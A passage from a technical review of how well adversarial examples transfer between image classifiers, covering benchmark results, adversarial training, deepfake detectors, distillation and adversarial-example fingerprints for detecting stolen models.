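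| Targeted, 16/255 | OPS | 100.0% | 20.2% | 4.4% | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| Targeted, 4/255 | OPS | 95.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

With the same source and three targets, the average ranges from 0% to 71.9% depending on the attack. In every row, the attack fooled the source at least 95% of the time, so the low averages aren't due to attacks failing on the source.

All seven untargeted attacks at 16/255 rank the targets in the same order, with ConvNeXt-B first, Swin-B second and ViT-B last. At 4/255, six still do, while PGD puts Swin-B ahead of ConvNeXt-B by 0.2 percentage points, or one image out of 500. This agreement is encouraging for rankings, but three targets have only six possible orders, and the order may have little to do with similarity to ResNet-50, the source model. OPS examples made on ConvNeXt-B instead also fooled ViT-B least often, at 92.8%, compared with 96.6% for Swin-B and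 97.2% for ResNet-50. ViT-B may be harder to fool with transferred attacks whatever the source model.

The order changes under targeted attacks. With OPS at 16/255, ViT-B gave the chosen wrong label for 53 images and Swin-B for 22, a difference too large to be explained by chance. In the untargeted test they made almost the same number of mistakes, 325 and 336 respectively. So ResNet-50 looks about equally similar to both if any mistake counts, but more similar to ViT-B if the networks have to make the same mistake.

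Some other attacks are harder to interpret when the goal is a chosen label. One called AWT reached 50.2% in the untargeted test at 16/255, just behind the second-best attack. In the targeted test, it fooled the source only 13.6% of the time, and at 4/255 it never did. Its targeted transfer rate of zero is therefore a failure of the attack and can't be used to judge how similar the targets are to the source.

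### Do large budgets measure damage to the image?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that untargeted transfer at 16/255 can overestimate how much networks share. A large perturbation may spoil an image's content, and many networks would then fail on it even if they shared no weaknesses. They therefore recommend 4/255 as the main test. Targeted attacks also reduce this risk, since general damage is unlikely to push several networks toward one chosen label out of 1,000.

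They cite the choice of source network as further evidence, because adversarial examples made with plain PGD on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time. This shows how much the result depends on the source network, but it does not directly measure damage.

The size of the budget can't be the whole explanation. PGD had the same budget of 16/255 as OPS but fooled the three targets only 6.2% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, even FGSM, which uses the full budget on nearly every pixel, fooled Swin only 19.4% of the time, compared with 96.3% for OPS. If a change of 16/255 were enough to ruin the image, FGSM should have done much better.

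The pattern of the perturbation must then be what matters. OPS could be finding weaknesses that the networks share, or it could be making patterns that cover up the object more effectively. A simple control to help separate these explanations would be to subtract each perturbation instead of adding it, or to add it to a different photograph. This would keep its size and texture but remove its fit to the image, so any remaining mistakes would mostly reflect damage. The study does not include this control. Until someone runs it, the possibility of damage is a good reason for caution about high rates at 16/255, but we don't know how much of the 71.9% damage caused.

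Attacks still transfer between related networks at a lower budget. At 4/255, Djilani and colleagues used a WideResNet-50-2 to attack an ordinary ResNet-50, a narrower version of the same design. Eight of their nine transfer attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time, and the best reached 90%. For attacks from ResNet-50 on ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B and ViT-B, the best average success rate at that budget was 14.3%. The attacks and images differ, but a gap this large suggests that 4/255 separates closely related networks from distantly related ones quite well, whereas the strongest attacks at 16/255 fool nearly every network.

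### Floors and ceilings

Transfer rates are least informative near 0% and 100%. In the benchmark, OPS examples fooled MobileNet-v2 98.6% of the time and Inception-v3 98.7%. With I-FGSM, the rates were 33.6% and 17.7%, a gap of about 16 points. When an attack almost always succeeds, its transfer rates don't reflect the differences between the networks.

When few adversarial images transfer, the counts are too small to compare targets reliably. PGD at 4/255 fooled Swin-B on 18 of the 500 images and ViT-B on 7. SAT's logarithm magnifies such differences between low rates. A one-way score would put these two targets 0.94 apart because of 11 images, but it would put targets with rates of 83.4% and 65.0% only 0.25 apart, although that difference comes from 92 images. Targeted PGD gives no information, because every rate is zero and every score is at SAT's minimum. Adversarially trained targets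 cause the same difficulty, since most transfer attacks from ordinary networks fool them on fewer than 3% of images at 4/255.

In the benchmark, attacks of medium strength gave the widest spread between targets, so an attack that fools a typical pair about half the time is a sensible choice for telling pairs apart. But no single setting will suit a set that contains both near-copies and unrelated designs. Running the same attack at several budgets would avoid this problem, because differences among close pairs would show at small budgets and differences among distant pairs at large ones.

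Adding steps can raise or lower the similarity estimate, depending on the attack. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that I-FGSM transferred better with a larger budget and usually better with fewer steps. With momentum, more steps can help. When Djilani and colleagues used five times as many steps, the success rate of MI-FGSM on an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 88.8% to 93.8%.

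### What a study has to report

Transfer rates can differ widely between studies even when their main settings match. The 2026 benchmark and the July 2026 study both used ResNet-50 as the source, OPS as the attack, a budget of 16/255 and images from the same collection, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the benchmark's code in the July study. OPS fooled the benchmark's ViT 90.6% of the time and its Swin 96.3%, but the rates in the July study were 65.0% for ViT-B and 67.2% for Swin-B.

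Part of the gap comes from the choice of images, because the July study used only images that every network classified correctly, whereas the benchmark's rates can include images the network gets wrong even without an attack. This explains at most a few points, since I-FGSM examples fooled the benchmark's ViT only 7.5% of the time. The rest may come from the particular trained networks or from the step size, which was 1.6/255 in the benchmark and a quarter of the budget in the settings listed for the July study. Specifying the attack, the design and the budget was therefore not enough to make the numbers comparable.

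To interpret a transfer rate, readers need to know the exact trained networks, the attack and the number and size of its steps, the perturbation budget, the goal, and the rule for choosing images. They also need the attack's success rate on its own source network, which would have revealed the problem with AWT's targeted rate of zero, and the number of images, without which they can't tell whether a swap in the ranking is noise. Reports should give results for each direction separately and for several sources and targets. Otherwise readers will mistake a fragile target for a similar one, as may have happened throughout the 2021 table. Measuring the error rate for a perturbation of the same size and texture that was not made for the image would show how much of the transfer rate comes from general damage.

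Testing at least two different kinds of attack, such as PGD and VMI-FGSM, would show whether the similarity ranking stays the same and how much the estimates change. Researchers should also attack both networks at once before concluding that they are dissimilar.

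## What adversarial training does to transfer

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, so fewer attacks transfer to it. Several studies conclude that robust networks resemble one another more than ordinary networks do, which should make attacks transfer between them more easily. A plain transfer rate does not separate these two effects.

### Do robust networks learn the same features?

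*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) found that networks with different architectures become more similar as they become more robust. The researchers changed the images before comparing the networks' internal activations. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) explains why this change is needed, using two imaginary networks, one that recognises cats by their ears and another that recognises them by their tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the two networks' activations rise and fall together, and CKA gives a high score even though the networks detect different features.

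To separate such features, Jones and colleagues used image inversion. They took a seed image s of one class, such as a toucan, and a target image t of another, such as a cat. They then adjusted the seed's pixels by gradient descent until the network's last activations before the output came close to those for the target:

minimise over s: ‖Rep(s) − Rep(t)‖

With the tail network, this adds a cat's tail to the toucan but no ears, because ears would not bring the activations closer. The resulting picture contains no features that the ear network detects. Repeating this for many pairs gives a set of images that contain only the features one network uses, and CKA on those images is a stricter test of similarity.

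Across nine ImageNet architectures, the average CKA in Jones's post was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on inverted ones. As a network became more robust, its similarity to every other architecture rose, regardless of how robust the other network was. The overlap between robust and standard networks was asymmetric, possibly because standard networks use most of the features that a robust network uses, along with many others.

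Like an attack, inversion follows a network's gradient, changing a seed image until the network treats it as a target image. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, show that images inverted through standard networks look almost identical to the seed, while those inverted through robust networks contain recognisable parts of the target. An image inverted through a standard network is therefore much like a targeted adversarial example. Targeted attacks rarely transfer between standard networks, so low similarity on these images partly repeats that finding and is not fully independent evidence.

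Nanda, Speicher and colleagues arrived at the same measure at about the same time in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022). They trained two ResNets and two VGG networks on CIFAR-10, each with two random seeds. With standard training, mainly the ResNets scored high with each other. With adversarial training, networks with different architectures also scored high with each other, but scores dropped when one network had standard training and the other had adversarial training.

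Klabunde and colleagues then tested whether the effect holds across four measures of similarity and three datasets. With inverted images, similarity rose with robustness in all three datasets. With ordinary images, it rose consistently only on the full ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the only measure that rose significantly was the one that compares an image's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks.

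Robust networks agreed on the labels of ordinary images less often than standard networks did. Their lower accuracy explains some of this, since less accurate networks have more room to disagree. But when Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layer of each robust network and trained only the new layer, agreement rose above that of the original networks, even though accuracy fell. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the original final layers, which had turned similar activations into different answers.

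### A standard and a robust version of one design

In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. They generated PGD examples on each network with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Source | Standard ResNet-50 fooled | Robust ResNet-50 fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 5.6% | 32.2% |

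Six other attacks gave similar results, with at most 2.2% transfer from standard to robust models and 6.4% from robust to standard models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that a shared architecture is not enough for attacks to transfer.

Robust and standard networks can, however, share many attacks when the budget is large. At 16/255, PGD examples from the robust Swin-B fooled standard networks 78.5% of the time. They worked best on the standard Swin-B, at 95.6%, compared with 68.0% to 79.0% on the other three networks, so a shared design probably still helps. The two tests used different designs, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the budget.

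### Correcting for how hard the target is to fool

The 0.4% in the table is hard to interpret by itself, because even a direct attack fooled the robust ResNet-50 only 32.2% of the time. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore also report a normalised transfer rate, which divides the transfer rate by the target's own-attack rate:

N(A→B) = T(A→B) / T(B→B)

Demontis and colleagues compared this ratio with gradient alignment. For the two ResNet-50s, it is 0.012 (0.4/32.2) in one direction and 0.056 (5.6/100) in the other, so transfer between them stays low even after the correction.

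The next table gives the percentage of images on which attacks at 4/255 fooled each of four robust networks. The first figure in each cell is for PGD and the second is for OPS.

| Source | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2 / 13.4 | 1.4 / 0.8 | 8.4 / 9.0 | 3.6 / 3.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 / 8.8 | 14.2 / 4.4 | 7.4 / 9.6 | 5.0 / 4.6 |
| ViT-B | 7.4 / 6.8 | 1.6 / 0.8 | 42.0 / 17.4 | 5.4 / 3.6 |
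| Swin-B | 7.0 / 8.2 | 2.2 / 1.6 | 13.6 / 13.8 | 32.4 / 8.4 |

PGD examples made on ConvNeXt-B fooled ResNet-50 on 6.8% of images, and direct attacks fooled it on 32.2%, so the normalised rate is 6.8/32.2, or about 0.21. Averaged over all twelve pairs, the PGD transfer rate is 5.8% and the normalised rate is 0.18. For comparison, PGD examples from a standard ResNet-50 fooled standard versions of the other three networks 2.8% of the time. If direct PGD fools those targets nearly every time, their normalised rate is about 0.03.

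Normalising the transfer rate can change which networks look most alike. The robust ResNet-50's PGD examples fooled its standard counterpart on 5.6% of images and the three other robust networks on an average of 4.5%, so the plain rate puts it slightly closer to the standard network. It is closer to all three robust networks when the rate is normalised, scoring 0.10 to 0.20 with them and 0.056 with the standard network.

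The correction fails when the direct attack is weak. P2FA, another attack tested on the two ResNet-50s, transferred from the standard network to the robust one on 3 of 500 images, while PGD transferred on 2. But P2FA fooled the robust network directly on only 10 images, compared with 161 for PGD, so its normalised rate is 0.30, about 24 times PGD's. Nearly all of that difference comes from P2FA's weakness as a direct attack.

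OPS causes a milder version of the same problem. For ConvNeXt-B and ResNet-50, it raises the normalised rate from 0.21 to 0.66 (8.8/13.4), mostly because it is worse than PGD at attacking a robust network directly. The denominator should measure how fragile the target is, so it makes sense to use the strongest direct attack available for every comparison. Dividing the OPS transfer rate by PGD's direct rate gives 0.27 (8.8/32.2).

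### Robust networks that look unlike themselves

OPS examples made on the robust ConvNeXt-B fooled ViT-B on 9.6% of images but ConvNeXt-B on 4.4%. They also fooled ResNet-50 and Swin-B more often than they fooled ConvNeXt-B. At 16/255, the rates were 48.2% on ConvNeXt-B and 51.4% to 65.0% on the others. A similarity score based on these rates would violate the basic requirement that nothing is more similar to a network than the network itself.

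SAT averages both directions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With OPS at 4/255, ConvNeXt-B's score with itself is log 4.4, or 1.48. Its average rate with ViT-B is (9.6 + 0.8)/2 = 5.2%, which gives a higher score of 1.65. The two rates differ by only four images out of 500, which could be chance, but the one-way difference of 26 images is too large for that.

This is probably because ConvNeXt-B is the hardest of the four networks to fool, so OPS often fails on it even when the examples are made on ConvNeXt-B itself. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training can cause this problem for SAT. The anomaly disappears with PGD, where each source's examples worked best on that source.

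Normalising also helps, because every network then scores 1 with itself, and ConvNeXt-B scores 0.55 with ViT-B under OPS (9.6/17.4). A normalised rate can still exceed 1 when a transferred attack succeeds more often than the direct one.

This happened when Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked systems that answer questions about images. The systems shared a language model and differed only in the visual encoder, the network that processes the image. One used the standard encoder CLIP, and the others used FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP, which are robust encoders of the same design. At 16/255, examples made with TeCoA fooled the SimCLIP system on 34.8% of questions and direct attacks fooled it on 33.2%, which gives a normalised rate of 1.05.

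The same experiment also tests whether large perturbations simply ruin the image. At 16/255, examples made with CLIP fooled the robust systems less than 1% of the time, while examples made with one robust encoder fooled the others 24% to 35% of the time. Both had the same perturbation budget, so the size of the change can't explain the difference.

### Maps of sensitive pixels

To test whether robust networks are vulnerable in the same places, Wang, Zheng and colleagues built adversarial sensitivity maps. A map gives each colour value of each pixel one of three labels, based on the corresponding entry g of the input gradient:

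- 0 if |g| is at most 0.00001
- +1 if g is above that threshold
- −1 if g is below its negative

The similarity of two maps is the cosine of the angle between them. Because the entries are only 0, +1 and −1, this reduces to simple counting:

similarity = (shared entries with the same sign − shared entries with opposite signs) / √(n₁ · n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of nonzero entries in the two maps, and an entry is shared if it is nonzero in both. Suppose each map has 10,000 nonzero entries and 5,000 of them are shared, 4,000 with the same sign and 1,000 with opposite signs. The similarity is then (4,000 − 1,000)/10,000, or 0.3.

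Over 100 images, the similarity was near zero between standard networks and between standard and robust ones, but positive for every pair of robust networks. The normalised transfer rates at 4/255 followed the same pattern. The robust networks' maps concentrated on meaningful parts of the image, such as the object, while the standard networks' maps were noisy and spread out. Wang, Zheng and colleagues use this to explain why attacks transfer better from robust to standard networks than the other way round. An attack on a robust network changes regions that a standard network also responds to, whereas an attack on a standard network puts much of its perturbation on pixels that a robust network does not respond to.

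The maps have two weaknesses as a measure of similarity. First, the threshold is fixed, so scaling up a network's gradients adds nonzero entries to its map even if its decision boundary doesn't move. Robust networks have smaller gradients, so the threshold removes more of their entries. Second, the maps describe only the unaltered image. They show almost no similarity between robust and standard networks, although examples from the robust Swin-B transferred well to standard networks at 16/255.

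### Robust networks on the SAT scale

Hwang and colleagues measured SAT for five ResNet-18s that other researchers had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 by different methods. The average score was 3.15, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 23%. They had found a slightly higher score, 3.27, for ImageNet ResNet-50s trained with different regimes. So they concluded that the choice of adversarial training method matters about as much as that of ordinary training method.

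SAT does not correct for how hard robust networks are to fool, so this result does not necessarily contradict the claim that they become alike. Hwang and colleagues do not report how often PGD fools the five robust networks directly, but suppose it fooled each on 40% of images. Dividing the 23% transfer rate by 40% would give a normalised rate of 0.58. PGD fools the ResNet-50s almost every time, so their 26% transfer rate gives a normalised rate of about 0.26. By that measure, the robust networks would be more than twice as similar.

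Hwang and colleagues kept the design fixed and changed the method of adversarial training, while Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared four designs. Their results neither conflict with nor confirm each other, because robustness could bring different designs closer together without making all robust versions of one design nearly identical. A direct test would compare standard and robust ResNet-18s on the same dataset and report every network's own-attack rate.

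### Why slightly robust sources transfer best

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) linked adversarial training to better transfer in *Uncovering Universal Features*. Source models trained against small perturbations transfer better than standard ones, but this advantage shrinks and then disappears as the perturbations used in training get larger. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* attributes this pattern to a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity.

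Adversarial training smooths the loss because it penalises any rise in the loss near a training image. If the image is at a local minimum of the loss, the slope there is zero, and the largest rise within a distance ε is approximately

½ · σ · ε²

where σ is the strongest curvature in any direction. Training against this rise pushes the curvature down, and doubling ε makes the penalty four times as large. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the gain in smoothness outweighed the loss of gradient similarity only at small training budgets.

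The table shows how often PGD examples made on ResNet-50s fooled three standard networks on ImageNette.

| Attack budget | Source | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Standard | 11.2% | 17.5% | 7.6% |
| 4/255 | Adversarially trained | 14.7% | 20.5% | 15.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 28.7% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| 8/255 | Adversarially trained | 52.1% | 68.7% | 59.3% |
| 16/255 | Standard | 61.7% | 81.4% | 49.3% |
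| 16/255 | Adversarially trained | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.5% |

Adversarial training made the source's gradients less like those of the targets, yet the source's attacks transferred better in every column, which is a serious problem for reading transfer as similarity. In some of the CIFAR-10 results, the loss of similarity does show up as lower transfer. At 4/255, adversarial training of a ResNet-18 source raised transfer to VGG-16 from 42.3% to 50.3%, but lowered transfer to DenseNet-121, the target that the standard source's attacks fooled most often, from 70.7% to 65.3%.

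The paper suggests that gradient similarity falls because adversarial examples differ from natural images, so a robust network effectively learns from a different set of data. To test this, the researchers trained source models on data altered in other ways, such as by pasting part of one picture into another (CutMix). These changes also reduced gradient similarity and transfer. With the strongest CutMix setting, transfer from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 fell from 54.3% to 13.5% at a perturbation limit of 4/255. SAM, which smooths the loss without changing the data, raised transfer to 76.1%. Both results fit the explanation, though the link to unnatural images remains a hypothesis.

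### Robust sources across many architectures

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested robust sources on a larger scale. They assembled standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 convolutional networks and transformers, then chose four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets. Their attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged over copies of the image at different brightness levels. The attack budget was 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked images, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

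| Source | Robust targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The figures include mistakes the networks would make even on unaltered images, and robust networks usually make more of those. This weakens Awad and colleagues' conclusion, based on the lowest figure of 13.16%, that robust networks are especially vulnerable to one another. If the robust targets started at 60% accuracy and the standard ones at 75%, attacks from robust sources would have lowered their accuracy by almost the same amount, about 47 and 48 percentage points.

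Comparing sources on the same targets avoids this problem. Switching from standard to robust sources lowered the accuracy of standard targets by 6 points and that of robust targets by 35. If robust networks were better sources for every target, the two drops should have been closer. The larger drop for robust targets suggests that robust networks share weaknesses that attacks on standard networks tend to miss. Robust sources were also more effective for attacks between convolutional networks and transformers, so a common architecture can't be the whole reason.

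However, the robust networks may have become alike partly because Awad and colleagues trained them all with the same method, Free Adversarial Training, which reuses each batch of images several times to save computation. Repeating the test with source and target networks trained by different methods would show how much of the effect comes from robustness itself.

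## Transfer between networks with a known common origin

If transfer measures similarity, attacks should transfer better between a network and one derived from it than between unrelated networks. Researchers can test this when they know how the two networks were made, for example when they trained one starting from the other's weights or on its outputs. Attacks usually do transfer better between related networks, but the size of the difference varies greatly, and attacks often transfer well enough between unrelated networks that they could be mistaken for related ones.

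### Sixty deepfake detectors

In September 2026, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira separated several kinds of relationship in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*. They trained 60 networks to tell real faces from manipulated ones, one for every combination of:

- six backbones, of which three were convolutional (ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three were transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T)
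- two kinds of pretraining, on ImageNet or on face recognition
- five training sets, containing swapped faces, re-enacted faces, wholly synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four types

For each detector, they then altered 2,000 manipulated images so that it would call them authentic, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested the altered images on the other 59 detectors. One attack was a version of AutoAttack. The other, CW-EOT, looks for a change that still works after small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and added noise. Both attacks fooled the detector they targeted more than 99% of the time on average.

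To isolate one factor, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that matched in everything else. To measure the effect of the backbone, for instance, they held the source's and the target's pretraining and training data fixed, and compared pairs that shared a backbone with pairs that didn't. The table shows how many percentage points each shared trait added to the transfer rate.

| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
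|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight effects are statistically significant and large compared with the average transfer rates of 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. But the factors rank differently under the two attacks. Suppose detector A shares its backbone but not its pretraining with B, and its pretraining but not its backbone with C. Going by these averages, A would look more similar to B under AutoAttack and more similar to C under CW-EOT.

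Neither answer is wrong, because A has something in common with both. A transfer rate therefore mixes several kinds of similarity, and how much each one counts depends on the attack. Hwang and colleagues found that PGD and AutoAttack gave nearly the same SAT scores, so their conclusion that base architecture matters most may partly reflect the kind of attack they used.

Detectors that share pretraining also don't always have a common origin, since they can start from the same weights only if they share a backbone too. The design of the study implies that 750 of the 870 matched comparisons for pretraining were between different backbones. Even if the other 120 had gone from no transfer to complete transfer, they would have added only 13.8 points to the average. So at least 7.5 of the 21.3 points under CW-EOT came from detectors that had no inherited weights in common. Under AutoAttack, inherited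 weights could account for the whole effect of shared pretraining.

Adversarial examples do not always transfer well between networks that share training data, either. Under CW-EOT, detectors trained on all four types of manipulation had transfer rates of 24% to 34% with those trained on swapped, re-enacted or synthetic faces. The rates were only 13% to 14% with those trained on edited faces, even though the full training set also included edited faces.

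Averages over sources also hide a lot of shared weakness. For each target, Mamede and colleagues excluded every source that had the same backbone or had been trained on all of the target's manipulated training images, which left 30 or 40 sources. At least one adversarial example from the remaining sources worked for 29.7% of images with AutoAttack, 62.6% with CW-EOT and 64.5% with both together. Each image got at least 60 attempts, so an attacker couldn't expect these rates from a single try.

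The study has only one training run per detector, so it can't show how much these effects would vary with a new random seed. Many of the detectors were also mediocre on types of manipulation they weren't trained on.

### Fine-tuning from a parent network

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) tested inherited weights more directly. They trained a parent network on MNIST and a second network on 74 images from USPS, another set of handwritten digits. The second network started from the parent's weights, from the weights of a third network that had also been the parent's starting point, or from random weights. The attack was one-step FGSM with a budget of 0.125, on images with pixel values from −1 to 1.

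| How the second network started | Fooled by the parent's examples |
|---|---|
| From the parent's weights | 82% |
| From the same third network as the parent | 29% |
| From random weights | less than 20% |

Fine-tuned networks resisted direct attacks better than networks trained from scratch, so fragility doesn't explain this result. The parent's adversarial examples fooled the fine-tuned network more often than a direct FGSM attack did, which would give a normalised transfer rate above 1.

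The contrast is probably larger than usual, though. Further training on 74 images may leave a network very close to its parent, and a network trained from scratch on 74 images has learned the task less well than the one it is compared with. In one exception, two networks for coloured digits both started from a network trained on MNIST, but the shared start did not make attacks transfer better, after allowing for how well each network resisted direct attacks. Zhang, Song and colleagues suspect that the handwritten digits were too different from the coloured ones for much of the common start to survive.

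Even when a network inherits its parent's weaknesses, the parent may not be the best source of attacks on it. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) describes attacks on systems built from foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that others adapt to their own tasks. The adapted systems inherited weaknesses, but two that used a ViT-B backbone were more vulnerable to examples made on ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, than to those made on the matching source. Using transfer rates to identify the parent of these two systems would therefore have pointed to the wrong network.

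### What a student inherits from its teacher

A distilled student imitates a teacher's outputs or internal activations but starts from its own weights. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, tested whether the student also picks up the teacher's weaknesses. They attacked a ResNet-50 teacher on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with I-FGSM, kept the examples that fooled it, and tried them on several ResNet-18s. These examples fooled a ResNet-18 trained without the teacher 44.2% of the time and the distilled ResNet-18s 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the distillation method.

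The increase held for two other pairs of convolutional networks. To check whether distillation had made students easier to fool in general, Ojha and colleagues attacked one set of students with examples made on an unrelated network, and the gap between distilled and independent students disappeared. So the students had inherited something specific to their teacher. But a gap of 4 to 8 points is small next to the 44% of attacks that transfer to an unrelated network anyway. When the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a ResNet-18, there was no clear gap.

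*Teach Me to Trick* (2025) examines transfer from a student to a network other than its teachers. Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to imitate a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, switching between the two teachers every four passes through the data. They then generated adversarial examples on the student and tested them on a GoogLeNet. FG is a one-step attack like FGSM, but it limits the overall length of the change to the input.

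| Examples made on | FG | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 78% | 86% | 95% |
| Both teachers together | 69% | 77% | 96% |
| GoogLeNet itself | 80% | 88% | 100% |

PGD gave the student its highest transfer rate, but only the one-step attacks worked better from the student than from the teachers. To explain this, Pradhan and colleagues plotted, for each network, the region around one photograph of a cat where the network gave the right answer. Close to the photograph, the student's boundary nearly coincided with GoogLeNet's and with the two teachers' combined boundary. Farther out, the teachers' regions were wide and irregular, while the student's was small and almost circular. They concluded that the student copies the boundary only near the data, and that PGD does less well because it moves into areas the student never learned.

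This is plausible, since a student learns from the teachers' outputs only on the training images. But the experiment is weak evidence for it. All the attacks changed the pixels by the same average amount, about 25 out of 255, so PGD's examples were no farther from the original images than the one-step examples. With PGD, the teachers also reached 96%, so the student could hardly do better. And the comparison lacks a ResNet-18 trained without teachers, which might have been just as good a source.

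### Examples that fool only copies

The owner of a network may want to know whether somebody else's network is a stolen copy. Often the owner can only send inputs to the suspect network and read its answers. A fingerprint is a set of inputs, usually adversarial examples, to which the owner's network gives particular wrong answers. If the suspect network gives the same wrong answers often enough, the owner concludes that it is a copy.

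Ordinary adversarial examples are poor fingerprints for identifying stolen networks because they can also fool independently trained ones. In the SAT survey, ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seed had a transfer rate of about 69%. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) therefore requires uniqueness, meaning that an independently trained network should not give the fingerprint's label.

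Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, published in its final form in 2021, turned this idea into a score. For an example x with the wrong label t, let P_copies be the share of copies that answer t, and P_independent the share of independent networks that do. Then

conferrability = P_copies · (1 − P_independent)

An example that fools 90% of copies and 30% of independent networks scores 0.63. One that fools every network scores 0, although it transfers perfectly by ordinary standards.

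To find examples with high scores, Lukas and colleagues trained 18 copies of a CIFAR-10 network on that network's answers and 18 independent networks on the true labels. They searched for image changes that raised the score across all 36 networks and kept only examples that scored at least 0.95.

Even the examples selected this way often transferred to independent networks. On networks not used in the search, examples with a budget of 0.01 per pixel produced the chosen wrong label in copies 85% of the time and in independent networks 42% of the time. With a budget of 0.15, the figures were 98% and 75%, so larger changes made the fingerprint less specific. Lukas and colleagues found that the examples mostly involved similar classes, such as cats and dogs. A network that misclassifies a cat is likely to call it a dog, whoever trained it. Training on the same data probably also increased transfer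 to the independent networks.

The gap was still wide enough for the test, using 100 examples, to rank all ten unseen copies above all ten independent networks. IPGuard, an earlier fingerprint that uses inputs close to the owner's decision boundary, did little better than chance on the same task. Its examples matched 17.6% of the time on copies and 16.3% on independent networks, probably because retraining moves the boundary past such inputs.

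The fingerprint survived fine-tuning and most other changes, including the removal of up to 80% of the weights. Lukas and colleagues found two ways to defeat it:

- A thief can train the copy adversarially from scratch. The match rate fell to 15%, while the copy was about as accurate as the original.
- A thief who has the owner's training images can start from a network pretrained on other data and adapt it using the owner's answers. The copy then needs so little training that it may not pick up the owner's weaknesses.

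### When ordinary transfer produces a false match

In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) played a dishonest accuser who reverses the selection, looking for examples that fool as many independent networks as possible instead of avoiding them. They trained their own network on half of CIFAR-10 and accused a network with a different design, trained on the other half.

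Under the scheme of Lukas and colleagues, the innocent network matched on 94.3% of the examples. The accusation would succeed whether a judge set the threshold at the average for copies and independent networks (57.5%) or at the lowest rate for any copy (87%). Amazon's commercial face analysis service matched on 68.4% of the examples made on a network trained with public photographs, which is also above both thresholds for that task.

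So a high match rate is evidence of copying only if the examples fail on networks known to be independent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge should either train several such networks and reject any fingerprint that identifies them as stolen, or generate the fingerprint without the accuser's help. Adversarial training of the accused network also reduced the false match from 94.3% to 32.5%, but lowered the network's accuracy by about three percentage points.

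Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IrisFP*, describe the difficulty that remains for honest owners. Inputs near a decision boundary are specific to one network, but a small modification can move the boundary past them. Inputs deep inside the region of the wrong class survive modification, but independent networks are more likely to agree on them. Geng and colleagues place their inputs near the point where the boundaries of all classes meet, group several of them into one fingerprint, and rank the fingerprints by how well they separate known copies from known independent networks:

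d = (μ_copies − μ_independent) / √(½(σ²_copies + σ²_independent))

Here μ is the average match rate in each group and σ is its standard deviation. If copies match 80% of the time and independent networks 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points in both groups, d is 5. With a standard deviation of 25 points, d is 2, because the groups overlap more.

### Comparing boundaries to trace descent

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Lineage Closeness Analysis*, went back to measuring the boundaries themselves. From each of 100 training images, they move along the sign of the source network's gradient until the source changes its answer, and again until the other network does. The image counts as a match if the two networks give the same label before the change and the same new label after it. The score is

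s = (1 − average gap between the two distances) × (share of images that match)

The average covers only the matching images. If 60 of the 100 match and the average gap is 0.1, the score is 0.54. This is the inter-boundary distance of Tramèr and colleagues with a check on the labels.

The choice of images matters as much as the formula. Tang and colleagues first discard images that no longer match after slight changes to the source. They then discard those that also match on independently trained networks, because nearly all networks share some parts of the decision boundary, and matches there are not evidence of common descent.

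They classified two networks as related if the score exceeded 0.35, and tested this rule on 198 pairs. The table shows how many pairs each method classified as related. The methods include their own implementation of Lukas and colleagues' fingerprint, and ModelDiff, which compares two networks' patterns of response to test inputs.

| True relation to the source | Pairs | Tang and colleagues | Lukas and colleagues | ModelDiff |
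|---|---|---|---|---|
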